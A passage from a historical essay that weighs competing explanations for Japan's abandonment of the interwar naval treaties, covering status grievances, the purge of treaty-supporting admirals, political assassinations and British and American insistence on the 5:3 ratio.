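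Fear of American building could also have been a reason to keep the treaties, because they were the only legal limit on it. Wakatsuki Reijiro, the former prime minister who had led Japan's delegation in 1930, drew that conclusion. In October 1933 he warned that if the next conference failed, the resulting race with the United States would be disastrous for Japan, according to the Evening Post's *Attitude of Japan* (1933). For alarm to lead them to abrogate the treaties, Japanese leaders also had to believe that Japan would manage better with no limit on either side.

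The same difficulty affects the walkout of 1936. A treaty that limited only the size of ships would not have restrained American numbers, which helps explain why Japan wanted limits on total tonnage as well. But leaving did not restrain them either. American building was also still incomplete, since the US Navy did not reach its treaty limits in destroyers and submarines until fiscal year 1938.

### The opposite view: America built too little

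Swanson's argument that weakness invites aggression suggests almost the opposite explanation, that the American failure to build warships before 1933 encouraged Japan to challenge the ratio. The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the modern navy calls the American attempt to disarm by example "both dangerous and unsuccessful". Andrade points out that the London treaty allowed the United States, but not Britain or Japan, to expand its fleet considerably, and that Congress did not take the opportunity.

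The American navy had asked for the ships. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill to build the fleet to treaty strength by 1936, at a cost of more than $500 million, but Congress took no action. That October the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, proposed a steady building programme for each year from 1932 to 1936. President Hoover did not want to help revive naval competition. Will Wood, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, met him on 12 September 1931, six days before Japan's army attacked in Manchuria, and told reporters afterwards that "no wars are in sight".

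In December 1932 Japan proposed equality with the United States in destroyers and submarines, where the Americans had let much of their fleet age, and less than equality in battleships, where the American lead was intact. The proposals fit this explanation quite well, but Japan also classed destroyers and submarines as defensive, which would explain the same pattern. And by 1934 Japan wanted equality in total tonnage, including battleships, although American neglect of smaller ships had not reduced the American lead in battleships.

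Some evidence suggests that American building, once it began, discouraged a race. In 1935 American diplomats in Tokyo reported that older Japanese naval officers wanted to delay matters so that younger ones could see how hopeless it would be to compete with the United States. The report, in the U.S. State Department's files, records the diplomats' impression of what these officers hoped, and it came after Japan had given notice, so it cannot show that earlier building would have kept Japan in the treaty.

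Some American senators had foreseen that neglecting the navy and then expanding it suddenly could alarm other countries. In July 1930 David Walsh of Massachusetts asked the Senate to declare that the United States intended to build all the tonnage the London treaty allowed by 1936. Other countries would then have known what to expect and had less reason to see later construction as the start of a new naval race. Andrade finds that the navy's supporters wanted to avoid repeating the 1920s, when Congress refused steady building and then alarmed other governments by authorising many ships at once. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected Walsh's proposal.

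The General Board's plan was large, at about 77 ships over five years, but it would have started before the quarrel over Manchuria soured relations with Japan. Japan's navy would probably still have asked for a better ratio in 1935, since it had wanted one since 1921. But it would not have spent three years close to equality in auxiliaries and then watched the United States set out to build more than a hundred ships.

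## The case that the ratio was an insult to Japan's status

According to the fourth explanation, the treaty ratio publicly ranked Japan below Britain and the United States, and by 1934 the Japanese were no longer willing to agree to it. Alarm at American shipbuilding would explain why Japan wanted more ships, but not why its delegates insisted in 1934 on the principle of equality while promising not to build an equal fleet.

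### Rank, security and prestige

Status is a state's recognised rank among other states. The political scientist Steven Ward, whose book on status is debated in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019), stresses recognition. He argues that if recognition did not matter, any government could simply declare that it had the rank it wanted, and status would cause little conflict.

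Security differs from status because it depends on whether a country could survive an attack. A fleet 70 percent as strong as America's might have made Japan secure without making it an equal. A common upper limit would have given Japan equal status at any level of tonnage.

Prestige can also mean a reputation that makes other governments give way. Grew, the American ambassador, used the word this way in a despatch that reached Washington in January 1935. He wrote that in Japan "the principal basis of prestige is force", and that the United States had lost prestige by protesting over Manchuria and then doing nothing. A government that wants prestige only for its usefulness will give it up for something more useful, while one that wants rank for its own sake will make sacrifices to get it. Kanti Bajpai, one of Ward's reviewers, doubts that historians or rival governments can easily tell these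 motives apart.

### The insults of 1919 and 1924

At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan asked for a clause on racial equality in the League of Nations' covenant. Australia and the United States suspected that the clause was meant to open their borders to Japanese immigrants, and Britain opposed it partly to please Australia. President Wilson ruled that it needed a unanimous vote, which ensured its defeat. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) quotes a warning from the Japanese delegate Makino Nobuaki that pride is "one of the most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action".

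The second insult directly concerned immigration. Under an informal agreement of 1908, Japan itself limited emigration to the United States, and in return the Americans did not pass a law banning Japanese immigrants like the one they had passed against the Chinese. In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled that Japanese immigrants could not become citizens. The Immigration Act of 1924 then excluded everyone who was ineligible for citizenship. Japan was already limiting emigration, so much of the insult was that the ban was public and written into law.

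The naval ratio took a similar form, as a number in a published treaty that the powers argued over at one conference after another. Roger Dingman, in his history for the U.S. Naval Institute, concludes that years of negotiation had turned navies into "measuring sticks of safety and status". He adds that Britain and the United States may have refused Japan parity partly because they believed in their own racial superiority.

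In November 1934 Davis told Matsudaira that the Japanese public disliked the ratio because of a misunderstanding. Matsudaira answered that the real cause was resentment of the Immigration Act. He said the Japanese saw the Act as a deliberate attempt "to brand them as an inferior race" and saw the same judgement in the ratio. If he was right, American arguments about geography and equal security could not have helped, because they were still arguments for Japan to accept less.

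### Ward's theory of blocked ambition

Ward argues that a rising power can turn against the international order when it finds its claims to status permanently blocked. At first such a power usually wants a larger share of goods such as territory, ships or rank within the existing rules, which Ward calls distributive revisionism. If other states refuse in a way that seems unjust and final, the country faces what he calls status immobility.

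Some people then want to lash out at the institutions that seem rigged against them. Moderates also find it harder to defend taking part in those institutions, which helps hardliners at home. Policy may change because leaders lose faith in the order, try to appease the hardliners, or lose power to them. The result is radical revisionism, in which the country rejects the rules as well as wanting a larger share. Ward explains in his reply to Wohlforth and colleagues that the country rejects the rules in protest, not to gain status, since it no longer expects others to recognise its claims.

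Ward's main Japanese example is Japan's 1933 withdrawal from the League, not the naval notice. The League had rejected Japan's claim that it had acted legitimately in Manchuria, and Ward argues that Japan left even though it had nothing concrete to gain. He also suggests that leaving strengthened the hardliners in later debates.

Japan was still proposing ratios in December 1932, the League ruled against it early in 1933, and the demand for full equality hardened over the following year. This timing is consistent with extending the theory to the navy, but the American building programme began in the same months and could also explain the change. Oh also disputes the League example. He writes that Japan's leaders were not fully determined to leave until their army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe in February 1933, which they expected to bring economic sanctions and almost certain expulsion.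 If he is right, they may have left to escape a penalty.

Ward's distinction also separates the notice from the walkout. In 1934 Japan offered to sign a new treaty if the others accepted a common upper limit, so it was asking for a higher place within the system. In January 1936 it left a conference where the ratio had already lost most of its support, which looks more like a rejection of the system. Resentment of the ratio alone cannot explain the walkout, because the treaty the others signed that March contained no ratio. Ward's theory can explain it, but the navy's secret plan to build giant battleships can too.

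### What Japanese officials said

Kato Kanji, the leader of the fleet faction, made the claim to equal status most plainly when he wrote that every independent nation had a right to equality of armaments. According to Oh, he regarded national prestige as the real issue in the ratio dispute, and he blamed timid Japanese diplomacy for the Immigration Act. In March 1930 he urged the prime minister to reject the American terms. A Tokyo newspaper report in the US State Department's files quoted him as saying that Japan had already gone so far as "to surrender parity" by accepting 70 percent. He therefore considered parity Japan's right four years before the government demanded it. But he also called 70 percent the minimum for national security, so his argument rested on defence as well as status.

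Ambassador Saito told an audience in Philadelphia in November 1934 that the ratio involved "the question of prestige", according to the Press Association's *No Ratios*. He complained that Westerners looked down on Japan as "a spoiled child who may run amok at any moment". He also said that nobody thought an equal Japanese navy would endanger Britain or the United States, and that the real fear was of Japanese action in China. His complaint was about status, but it also suggests a practical reason to get rid of the ratio, which he was describing as a restraint on Japan in China.

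That same month, Japanese circles in London insisted that the demand for equality was "not a mere bargaining gambit" and claimed a moral right to a first-rank navy (United Press Association's *Naval Equality Demanded*). The Evening Post's *Naval Strengths* (1935) reports that Admiral Nagano told the 1935 conference that no navy could accept being inferior to any other. Such a rule is hard to justify on strategic grounds, since it would have entitled every country to as many ships as Britain.

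Osumi, the navy minister, relied more on the defence argument. In January 1934 he told parliament that Japan needed parity for its defence, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan's Naval Ambition* (1934). In March 1935 he told Gareth Jones (1935) that the three naval powers should "shake off the shackles of past circumstances" and stand as equals. But when Jones asked why Japan had ended the Washington treaty, Osumi said that scientific progress and international changes had made it inadequate, and that Japan could no longer depend on it for security.

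Jones then quoted another Japanese admiral, Suetsugu Nobumasa, who had reportedly said that Japan was easy to defend and that no invader could effectively blockade it. Jones asked why, in that case, Japan needed a navy as big as the American one. Osumi replied that newspapers were liable to misquote people and declined to comment. He could have answered that equality was a matter of honour, but he didn't. Perhaps he thought defence would sound more respectable to foreign readers. Even so, the interview is weaker evidence that Japan felt its status had been insulted than its talk of equal footing suggests.

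### Why Japan had accepted the ratio before

Less than three years after the racial equality clause was defeated, Japan accepted a ratio of 60 percent. In 1930, six years after the Immigration Act, it accepted another unequal treaty, which Matsudaira himself helped to negotiate. Roosevelt therefore dismissed Matsudaira's complaint about the Act as "nothing more or less than a smoke screen".

Oh argues that in the 1920s Japan's leaders gained status by accepting naval limits. They wanted a place among the countries they considered most civilised, and were willing to accept a smaller navy to get it. A policy paper for the Washington conference referred to removing "the stigma of a militaristic and aggressive nation". Japan's delegates reported with pleasure that the Americans had tried not to hurt Japan's feelings or honour.

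The Washington treaty could also be read as recognizing Japan's status, because its limits placed Japan well above France and Italy. In 1927, Japan's delegates to the Geneva conference still cited the wish to be "ranked among the nations supporting peace" as a reason for moderation. A crowd cheered the negotiators at Tokyo Station when they returned from London in June 1930.

The racial grievance was real in these years. Japan's defence policy of February 1923, written before the Immigration Act, mentioned anti-Japanese agitation in California and called the quarrel over "economic problems and racial prejudices" extremely difficult to solve. The Act caused nationwide protests. But Shidehara Kijuro, who became foreign minister in 1924, thought further complaints would only inflame both countries. In 1928 the navy's own research committee on arms limitation reported that most naval opinion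 held that the Washington system had benefited Japan.

Oh thinks the depression of 1930–31 changed this. The leaders who defended naval limitation had also promised that low spending and a return to the gold standard would make Japan stable and respected. They had cut armaments from 47.8 percent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930. When the economy collapsed, much of the public lost faith in the whole programme, and more people listened to officers who had always thought the ratio humiliating.

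Rohan Mukherjee puts more weight on how the powers treated Japan. He argues that a rising power will limit its own strength to join an institution that is open and fair, and that the naval system came to seem less open and fair after 1922. Oh also criticises this theory, replying that the conferences of 1927 and 1930 were about as open and fair as the first and that Japan took part in both willingly.

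Oh's account explains the long delay between the two clearest racial insults and the break better than Ward's does. But it also makes status a weaker cause. If the Japanese could live with the ratio until the depression, then the depression and the people who exploited it were responsible for much of the break. Oh's dates don't fit perfectly either. He thinks the old consensus had fallen apart by 1932, yet at the end of that year Japan was still willing to accept fewer battleships than the United States.

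### The navy's campaign for parity

Kato Kanji ran a public-relations campaign for the 70 percent standard before the 1930 conference, but most newspapers still supported the treaty and dismissed the navy's objections as "special pleading". After the treaty, its opponents in the navy tried again through press articles, speaking tours, navy leagues and ultranationalist societies. Osumi took up the cause as minister, and in January 1935 he told the upper house of parliament that Japan would meet a naval race resolutely even if the people had to live on rice gruel, according to the Evening Post's *Japan and Naval Race* (1935).

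Grew's despatch that month described anti-American feeling as "rampant in the press and the cinema". Even Rengo, a news agency that seldom expressed opinions, had circulated a statement that the Japanese navy had nothing to fear from the American one, largely because Japanese sailors were braver. This fitted poorly with Osumi's argument that Japan needed parity for its defence, but it would have appealed to national pride.

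In June 1935 Grew wrote that Japanese opinion had been "assiduously groomed to demand parity". He believed it might be "remoulded" if the younger officers came to see that they could not match the United States. He also reported some grounds for thinking that Osumi had backed the hardliners for tactical reasons and to keep order in the fleet, without being fully convinced they were right.

The navy used the grievance in its campaign, but its officers may also have believed in it. They could not create public anger at will, since a similar campaign had failed in 1930. Once the public had learned to see any ratio as a humiliation, a minister could not easily agree to one, whatever he privately thought. Matsudaira said in October 1934 that even a promise to stay below the common limit would be "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". According to minutes published by the Office of the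 Historian, Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, thought the Japanese needed concessions less than proof that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end.

### Telling grievance from pretext

The best evidence for the status explanation is Japan's repeated assurance that it would not build a fleet equal to the American one. Hirota said so in September 1934, and a delegation spokesman repeated it at the walkout. The Office of the Historian's minutes also record Matsudaira's view that agreement on the principle of parity would make "a tremendous difference in Japan". The right to build an equal fleet would have had little military value if Japan never used it, but it may still have mattered to a public that wanted recognition.

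These assurances have other possible explanations. Japan could not afford to match American numbers, and the navy hoped it would not have to. In December 1936 the navy minister told party representatives that the new building programme was not aimed at "quantitative parity". Grew reported that foreign naval attachés suspected Japan would seek "qualitative parity" instead, through larger battleships. An admiral could honestly say that Japan would not try to match the number of American ships while planning to defeat them with larger ones. Large battleships can also bring a country status, but only if other countries know about them, and the navy hid the size of Yamato's guns.

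When Britain offered Japan equal status without equal tonnage, Matsudaira replied that Japan would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance". Either motive could explain this reply. An admiral who only wanted ships would have refused because the offer withheld equal tonnage, and a patriot might have refused because he thought an empty title was a second insult. Other evidence could separate the two motives more clearly.

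| Test | If the grievance was sincere | If it was a pretext | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others offer a low common limit along with limits on ship size | Japan signs | Japan finds a new objection | They never offered it |
| The others propose a treaty with no ratio | Japan signs, or at least negotiates | Japan stays out | Japan stayed out |
| Officials bargain in private over immigration | They press for an end to the ban | They trade the issue for something else | In 1933 the Army Ministry was ready to make concessions on immigration if Washington accepted Manchukuo |
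| Naval officers discuss parity among themselves | They write about the insult | They write about ships and battles | Ishikawa's memorandum of 1933 dwelt on China and giant battleships |

The second test is the most informative because Japan actually faced that choice. The treaty of March 1936 would have bound Japan, Britain and the United States to identical rules, with no figure ranking one below another. Nagano's delegation could reasonably have complained that the treaty left the larger American fleet untouched, but that objection would have concerned ships rather than the insult of a published ratio. The third test is weaker because the army did not represent the navy, and neither Ishikawa nor the Army Ministry represented the crowds who had protested in 1924.

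## The case that moderates at home were purged and intimidated

In 1930 a civilian prime minister overruled the Naval General Staff and signed a naval treaty. In 1934 the government of Prime Minister Okada Keisuke, an admiral who had supported that treaty, gave notice to end the Washington treaty. The fifth explanation is that policy reversed because the treaties' defenders had been removed from the navy's senior posts and those who remained in public life feared assassination.

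### The right of supreme command

Article 11 of Japan's 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 let him determine their organisation and peacetime strength. By custom, the service staffs advised him on operations without going through the cabinet. The quarrel of 1930 was about the size of the fleet. The government regarded this as a matter of budgets and diplomacy, on which the cabinet advised the emperor. The naval staff's supporters said it was part of command, so the cabinet could not settle it without the staff's consent.

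The day after Hamaguchi's cabinet accepted the London terms, Kato Kanji, then chief of staff, told the emperor that he disagreed. Ota (2010), in *The Osumi Personnel Changes Reconsidered*, quotes the diary of the emperor's chief aide-de-camp. According to the diary, Kato said the treaty would require a change in the defence policy and force levels the emperor had approved in 1923, but did not claim that it would make Japan impossible to defend.

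Ota traces the split in the navy to this way of thinking. Kato Kanji judged a treaty by whether it fitted the approved defence policy, while Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had accepted the ratio in 1922, thought the navy should fit its plans to the government's policy. In a message from the Washington conference, Tomosaburo even told his subordinates to consider what to do with the Naval General Staff and to prepare for a civilian to become navy minister one day.

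The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* shows who took which side in 1930. Navy Minister Takarabe Takeshi and his deputy, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, supported the treaty, as did Okada and another senior admiral, Saito Makoto. Kato, his deputy Suetsugu Nobumasa, and Togo Heihachiro, the victor of Tsushima, opposed it, as did Inukai Tsuyoshi, the leader of the opposition party.

Suetsugu may have been the real leader of the naval opposition. Watanabe (2019), in *The Decline of the Navy's Treaty Faction in the Early Showa Years*, cites the memoirs of Hori Teikichi, who ran the ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau in 1930. Hori recalled that Kato would nearly settle a dispute while Suetsugu was at home with nosebleeds, then Suetsugu would return and undo the progress. Hori disliked Suetsugu, but Harada Kumao, who collected political news for the elder statesman Saionji Kinmochi,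 recorded much the same story.

The government won, and Kato resigned in June. His successor, Taniguchi Naomi, accepted the treaty but wanted more money for the navy. The cabinet had promised to remedy the treaty's "defects" when it could afford to, according to *Katō's final years*, a chapter on the admiral's later career. The navy asked for 500 million yen and would not go below 378 million. The new vice minister, Kobayashi Seizo, complained that the navy could "move neither hand nor foot" on the sum offered. Both men belonged to the treaty faction. They wanted ships as much as their opponents did, but they accepted that the cabinet had final authority over treaties.

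### Prince Fushimi and the rules of 1933

In February 1932 Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, a career naval officer and member of the imperial family, replaced Taniguchi as chief of staff. Fushimi held the post throughout 1933, although Hall names Kato Kanji as chief that year. Kato was by then a military councillor, a senior admiral who gave advice and had no command.

Officers who would have argued with Kato found it much harder to contradict Prince Fushimi, who wanted more power for the staff. Under rules that took effect in October 1933, the chief of staff drafted proposals on the size of the fleet and then consulted the minister. He also took over peacetime command of the navy from the minister. In 1930 the staff had needed a disputed reading of the constitution to claim a say over the size of the fleet, but now the navy's own regulations gave it one. The cabinet kept its power to make treaties,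 but the new rules made it harder for a navy minister to support one that the staff opposed.

Two ministry officials resisted the new rules to the end: Terashima Ken, who now headed the Naval Affairs Bureau, and Inoue Shigeyoshi, the head of its first section. Fushimi suggested replacing Inoue to speed things up.

### Osumi's removals

Osumi Mineo became navy minister for the second time in January 1933. Over the next two years he retired six admirals whom historians usually count among the treaty's supporters. According to Ota, four were apparently retired because they had worked for the London treaty, Terashima because he had opposed the new rules, and Sakano Tsuneyoshi because he belonged to a group of officers who knew the United States well. The dates below come from Ota and Watanabe.

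| Officer | Earlier role | Last regular post, and when he lost it | Left active service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanashi Katsunoshin | Vice navy minister during the London conference | Military councillor, March 1933 | 11 March 1933 |
| Taniguchi Naomi | Chief of staff after Kato, 1930–32 | Military councillor, September 1933 | 1 September 1933 |
| Sakonji Seizo | Senior naval aide to the London delegation | Commander of the Sasebo naval district, November 1933 | 31 March 1934 |
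| Terashima Ken | Head of the Naval Affairs Bureau, opposed the 1933 rules | Commander of the training squadron, October 1933 | 31 March 1934 |
| Hori Teikichi | Head of the Naval Affairs Bureau during the London conference | Commander of the First Squadron, November 1933 | 15 December 1934 |
| Sakano Tsuneyoshi | Naval attaché in Washington during the London conference | Head of the navy's publicity office, June 1934 | 15 December 1934 |

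Kato Kanji knew about some of these removals in advance. In his diary for 28 August 1933, after a talk with the vice chief of staff, he recorded an informal decision to get rid of Taniguchi and Sakonji.

The diaries contain conflicting accounts of who forced Terashima out. In September 1933 an evening newspaper reported that Kato meant to retire, and Kato blamed Terashima for planting the story. The affair caused trouble at the Yokosuka naval base, where many young hardliners served. On 27 September Osumi told Kato that he had already arranged for Terashima to leave on grounds of illness. Terashima had commanded the training squadron for eighteen days when he lost the post. Kato wrote that Prince Fushimi did not agree with the removal but would not prevent it. Iwamura Seiichi, the ministry's senior adjutant, heard from the vice minister that Terashima's manner during an argument over the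 new rules had angered Fushimi so much that Terashima could not keep his post. Ota thinks Fushimi probably took the lead in removing him.

The ministry still formally controlled appointments, so the prince's influence over them came from his rank. In May 1934 a new vice minister, Hasegawa Kiyoshi, complained that staff officers were discussing personnel matters he knew nothing about.

Sakano lost his post over a remark about domestic politics. Newspapers had reported that the navy would oppose a cabinet led by General Ugaki Kazushige, and Sakano told reporters that the navy stayed out of such matters. Hasegawa and three other senior officials asked Osumi to keep him, but Osumi dismissed him.

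Hori was probably the greatest loss. He had graduated first in his class at the naval academy, and Ota thinks he was very likely to become navy minister. As minister, he could have used his power over appointments to restore the treaty's supporters. His enemies accused him of being too slow to attack the Chinese forts at Woosung during the fighting around Shanghai in 1932. Watanabe argues that they chose this charge because they could not fault the ministry's handling of the treaty, which had followed the correct procedure, while the staff had repeatedly gone back on its agreements. In January 1934 Hori explained his conduct at Shanghai to the head of the personnel bureau, who answered that his account might well be true but nobody believed it.

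Watanabe finds that Osumi, the navy minister, tried to protect Hori. Hori lost his squadron in November 1933 but was promoted, and he stayed on the active list for another thirteen months, whereas Sakonji and Terashima had lasted only four to six months after losing their posts. In 1933 the board that reviewed senior officers was fairly evenly divided between supporters and opponents of the treaty. When it met on 26 October 1934, Sakonji, Kobayashi and Nomura Kichisaburo no longer sat on it, and it decided that Hori should leave the active list. Four days later, at a duck hunt, a drunken Osumi told Hori of the decision and said that he had not been able to support him to the end.

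Ota is less sympathetic and says Osumi attached himself to whoever had influence. Iwamura, who saw him at work every day, said he suffered from a disease of always saying yes. These judgements are compatible, since Osumi could have regretted losing Hori and still given in. Neither suggests that he was pursuing his own plan to end the treaties.

### The advice the navy lost

Kobayashi Seizo set out the treaty faction's reasoning in an essay on the London treaty. He argued that without a treaty Japan would face enormous building costs during a depression. If the navy alone kept getting money from an exhausted country, he wrote, it would end up like a suit of armour on a skeleton. He also objected to treating the staff's force requirements as an eternal law, because planners could find different ways of carrying out the same defence policy.

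Yamanashi and Hori had defended the treaty from inside the ministry in 1930, while Sakonji had tried to persuade the naval aides in London who opposed signing. By the end of 1933, none of the three held a regular post. Ota concludes that the ministry could no longer answer the staff's arguments for leaving the treaties. Iwamura had the same impression in September 1934, the month the policy of ending the Washington treaty went to the emperor. He wrote in his diary that the navy had driven out its ablest men, had nobody left who could look ahead, and could not even deal properly with the Foreign Ministry.

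Some moderates remained, however. On 8 June 1934 the military councillors and the commanders of the two main fleets met to discuss the coming naval talks. Kobayashi and Nomura argued for moderation against Kato and Suetsugu. Iwamura noted in his diary that the moderates were the men who had handled practical business, while the hardliners talked in abstractions. The diary does not record whether Kobayashi and Nomura wanted to keep the ratio or only to ask for equality more tactfully.

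Their opponents soon leaked the argument. Within days a captain on the naval staff was talking about the "soft" views of Kobayashi and Nomura. Hasegawa believed that Kato or Suetsugu had told an officer at the Kure naval yard, who then spread the story at Sasebo. An admiral who spoke for compromise in a secret meeting now had to expect the fleet to hear about it. On 27 June Suetsugu, now commander of the Combined Fleet, forwarded a hardline statement on naval limitation signed by the captains of his ships. Nagumo Chuichi, who later commanded the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, helped collect the signatures.

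### Murders, trials and plots

The man who shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station in November 1930 said the prime minister had violated the right of supreme command. In February and March 1932 members of a nationalist group killed Inoue Junnosuke, who had been Hamaguchi's finance minister, and Dan Takuma, head of the Mitsui conglomerate. On 15 May young naval officers and army cadets killed Inukai, by then prime minister, at his official residence.

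Only two of these four men had defended the London treaty in government. Dan was a businessman, and Inukai had attacked the treaty in 1930. Inukai's killers wanted to destroy party government and the influence of big business, and would have had reasons to kill him even without a naval treaty. The murders still mattered for naval policy because they ended party cabinets. The next two prime ministers, Saito and Okada, were admirals.

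The trials of 1933 gave Inukai's killers a large audience. The courts let them speak at length about corruption and the London treaty, much of the press admired their sincerity, and many people signed petitions for mercy. The courts sentenced none of them to death. Kobayashi wrote that the trials had revived the charge that the London treaty was ruining the country. Kato Kanji tried to take advantage of this in September, as judgement approached, by sending Fushimi papers on the supreme command dispute, including his own resignation statement of 1930. Ota sees this partly as an attempt to help the defendants. Fushimi told Kato to stop interfering, and Kato reluctantly agreed.

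People who had worked for the treaty remained targets. Time's *Japan*, published while Araki was army minister, describes a student who banged on Admiral Takarabe's door with a dagger hidden in his sleeve. It says most other naval officers considered Takarabe a traitor.

More plots came to light during the London talks of 1934. On 20 November the authorities arrested several young army officers and five cadets for planning a coup, according to the National Diet Library. Two of the officers protested from jail that rivals in the army had framed them. Grew heard that the plotters had meant to kill several high officials, including Count Makino, an adviser to the emperor. He also heard of a plan by others to attack politicians at the opening of parliament. He could not confirm either story but doubted that so many rumours could be baseless. He thought liberal opinion in Japan still existed but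 had become "inarticulate and largely impotent".

### What the diaries show about fear

The diaries and memoirs that Ota and Watanabe quote contain a good deal about pressure, mostly over appointments, but no one in these passages says that he changed his position on the treaties because he feared for his life. It is therefore an inference that politicians gave way on naval policy out of fear of assassination, though a reasonable one, because the danger was obvious and few ministers would have written down that they were afraid. But some civilians continued to speak out, including Wakatsuki, who gave his warning about a naval race in October 1933, after all these murders.

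There is better evidence that naval leaders feared losing control of their own officers. Ota concludes that the ministry purged the treaty's supporters partly to keep the younger hardliners quiet. He gives the same reason for why the ministry was slow to remove Kato's allies, whom many junior officers trusted. Grew had heard much the same about Osumi. Naval officers had murdered Inukai, so the ministry had good reason to worry about discipline.

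The plots of November 1934 came more than two months after the decision to end the Washington treaty. At most they could have discouraged second thoughts before Japan gave notice. The army revolt of 26 February 1936, in which soldiers murdered Saito and tried to kill Okada, cannot explain the walkout, which came six weeks earlier. The revolt even helped the navy ministry get rid of hardliners, because several officers close to Kato had links with the army faction behind it, and the ministry retired them in March.

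### Factions and policy in 1934

The fleet faction lost favour in the summer of 1934, but Japan's policy did not become milder, which weakens the claim that the faction's power explains the notice. That June and July, Kato tried to become prime minister and reportedly meant to make Suetsugu navy minister. Fushimi and Osumi went along with this for a while, but the emperor's advisers preferred Okada. By early July Kato and Suetsugu had also lost Prince Fushimi's trust because of the leaks and the captains' statement, as Osumi told Harada. The ministry then began to look for ways to restrain them. Yet by 7 September Okada's government had adopted a policy that gave Kato what he wanted.

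Defenders of this explanation can reply that Kato no longer needed to be in favour, because he and Suetsugu had already spread their views among the captains and the ministry had lost the officers who might have resisted. Okada also needed the navy's support to keep his cabinet together, since the navy minister had to be an officer and could bring down the government by resigning. Osumi had hinted at resigning during the 1933 budget dispute. This would explain why a prime minister who had supported the 1930 treaty ended the Washington one, though it assumes that Okada privately wanted to keep it.

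Yamamoto Isoroku does not fit neatly into either faction. He was one of Hori's closest friends, and in September 1934 he appealed to Fushimi to keep Hori in the navy. Fushimi sent back word that he cared deeply about fairness in appointments and that Yamamoto should not worry. A few weeks later Yamamoto was in London asking for a common upper limit. On 9 December, during the talks, he wrote to Hori that the navy's future was truly chilling. He doubted that he could save a service that treated its officers this way. Yamamoto was following instructions in London, so his speeches there do not prove that he personally wanted parity. But despite his anger over the purge, he presented the policy it had supposedly made possible.

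Nomura also defended ending the ratio that November, five months after he had argued for moderation. The labels "treaty faction" and "fleet faction" describe the navy of 1930 fairly well, because officers then had to take sides over a particular treaty. By 1934 men from both groups supported the same policy, at least in public. Osumi had begun on the ministry's side and moved closer to Kato as that side lost influence.

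Officers' careers may be a better guide to the purge's effects than their factions. The eight navy ministers Ota counts between 1912 and 1936 had spent an average of nearly six and a half years in the Navy Ministry and just over two on the staff before taking office. Six of them had been vice minister. After Osumi, most ministers had held their main headquarters posts on the staff. The purge therefore changed the kind of officer who became minister, even after Kato's group had lost its influence.

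### Whether the purge came before the decision

Most of the removals took place before Japan had settled its policy, so the purge was not simply a way of carrying that policy out. In December 1932 Okada was navy minister and Japan was still proposing ratios. Osumi succeeded him in January, and Yamanashi left the service in March. The demand for parity hardened from about September 1933, when Taniguchi retired and Terashima lost his bureau. Of the six officers, only Hori and Sakano were still on the active list in September 1934, and neither had a regular post. The board voted against Hori in October 1934, after the policy was settled, so his formal retirement cannot have helped to cause it.

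This order of events fits the explanation, but the American building programme also began in 1933, and Japan left the League that year. The purge also does not explain why officers wanted to end the ratio. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, describes strong and growing opposition to naval limitation during the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff. In a Japanese book of the same year, which Ota summarises, Asada argues that Kato Kanji's side had always held the majority in the navy. If so, the treaties had depended on a small group of officials who happened to hold the right posts. Their removal would help explain why the navy got its way in 1934 after failing in 1930.

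The walkout is harder to attribute to the purging and intimidation of moderates, because by then the ministry was removing hardliners too. In October 1935 it sent one of Kato's allies, Masaki Katsuji, to a minor post in the north with a former aide of Fushimi's to watch him. Okada told Harada around the end of that month that the navy was "all right now". Kato retired in November, and Suetsugu gave up his last command in December. A few weeks later Japan's delegation left the London conference.

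Kato's influence therefore cannot explain the walkout, but the changes of 1933 might, because Fushimi was still chief of staff, the new rules were still in force, and nobody had brought back Yamanashi or Hori. Ota believes that, with the leading thinkers on both sides gone, control of the navy passed to officials who had no strong policy and deferred to Fushimi on important questions. Such officials would probably not have pressed for a treaty limited to ship sizes and the exchange of information if the staff did not want one.

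## The case that Britain and the United States failed to adapt the ratios

Japan's moderates would have found naval limitation easier to defend if Britain and the United States had offered better terms. According to the sixth explanation, the two governments insisted on the 1922 ratios after conditions had changed, and offered Japan nothing it valued in return for accepting them again. They had warning by early 1934, when MacDonald mentioned to American diplomats an official announcement that Japan would seek a change of ratio, according to a telegram in the U.S. State Department's files.

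### A ratio without an exact basis

Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation at Washington, admitted at the time that the 5:3 ratio did not rest on any exact calculation of need. Hall quotes him as calling it "a practical principle of easy application". Hall considers the ratio a "disastrous mistake". It offended the Japanese and isolated the leaders who had accepted it. Because of the freeze on Pacific bases, it also did not let the British and American fleets meet Japan's on equal terms in the western Pacific.

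Japan had few alternatives in 1922. Russia had collapsed, Britain was giving up its alliance with Japan and moving closer to the United States, and no other country could have helped Japan oppose the Americans. By 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria, left the League of Nations and built its navy up to the treaty limits, while Britain had begun to worry about Germany.

Critics can fairly say that the powers should have been willing to change a ratio that nobody had calculated. But calculating one might not have helped Japan. Balfour thought an exact calculation would have shown that Britain had the worst of the bargain. When the Admiralty worked out its needs in 1934, it asked for seventy cruisers for Britain and no increase for Japan.

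### The argument in London

In November 1933 the British cabinet set up the Defence Requirements Committee to plan how to repair the worst weaknesses in the armed forces. Its members were the three chiefs of staff, the senior officials of the Treasury and the Foreign Office, and the cabinet secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey. Okubo Akira reports in *Britain and the Geneva Disarmament Conference (1932–1934)* that the committee proposed spending about £71 million extra over five years, when the annual defence budget was about £108 million. Ministers cut this to about £50 million. In July 1934 the cabinet approved the start of rearmament but kept seeking agreements to limit arms.

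Britain could not afford to prepare fully against both Germany and Japan. Sir Warren Fisher, the head of the Treasury, thought Germany was the greater danger and wanted to come to terms with Japan. He considered the United States "totally unreliable" as a protector against Japan. He proposed that Britain negotiate with Tokyo alone before the naval conference, to show its independence from Washington. Britain would tell the Americans that the ratio system was finished and that they could build as many ships as they liked.

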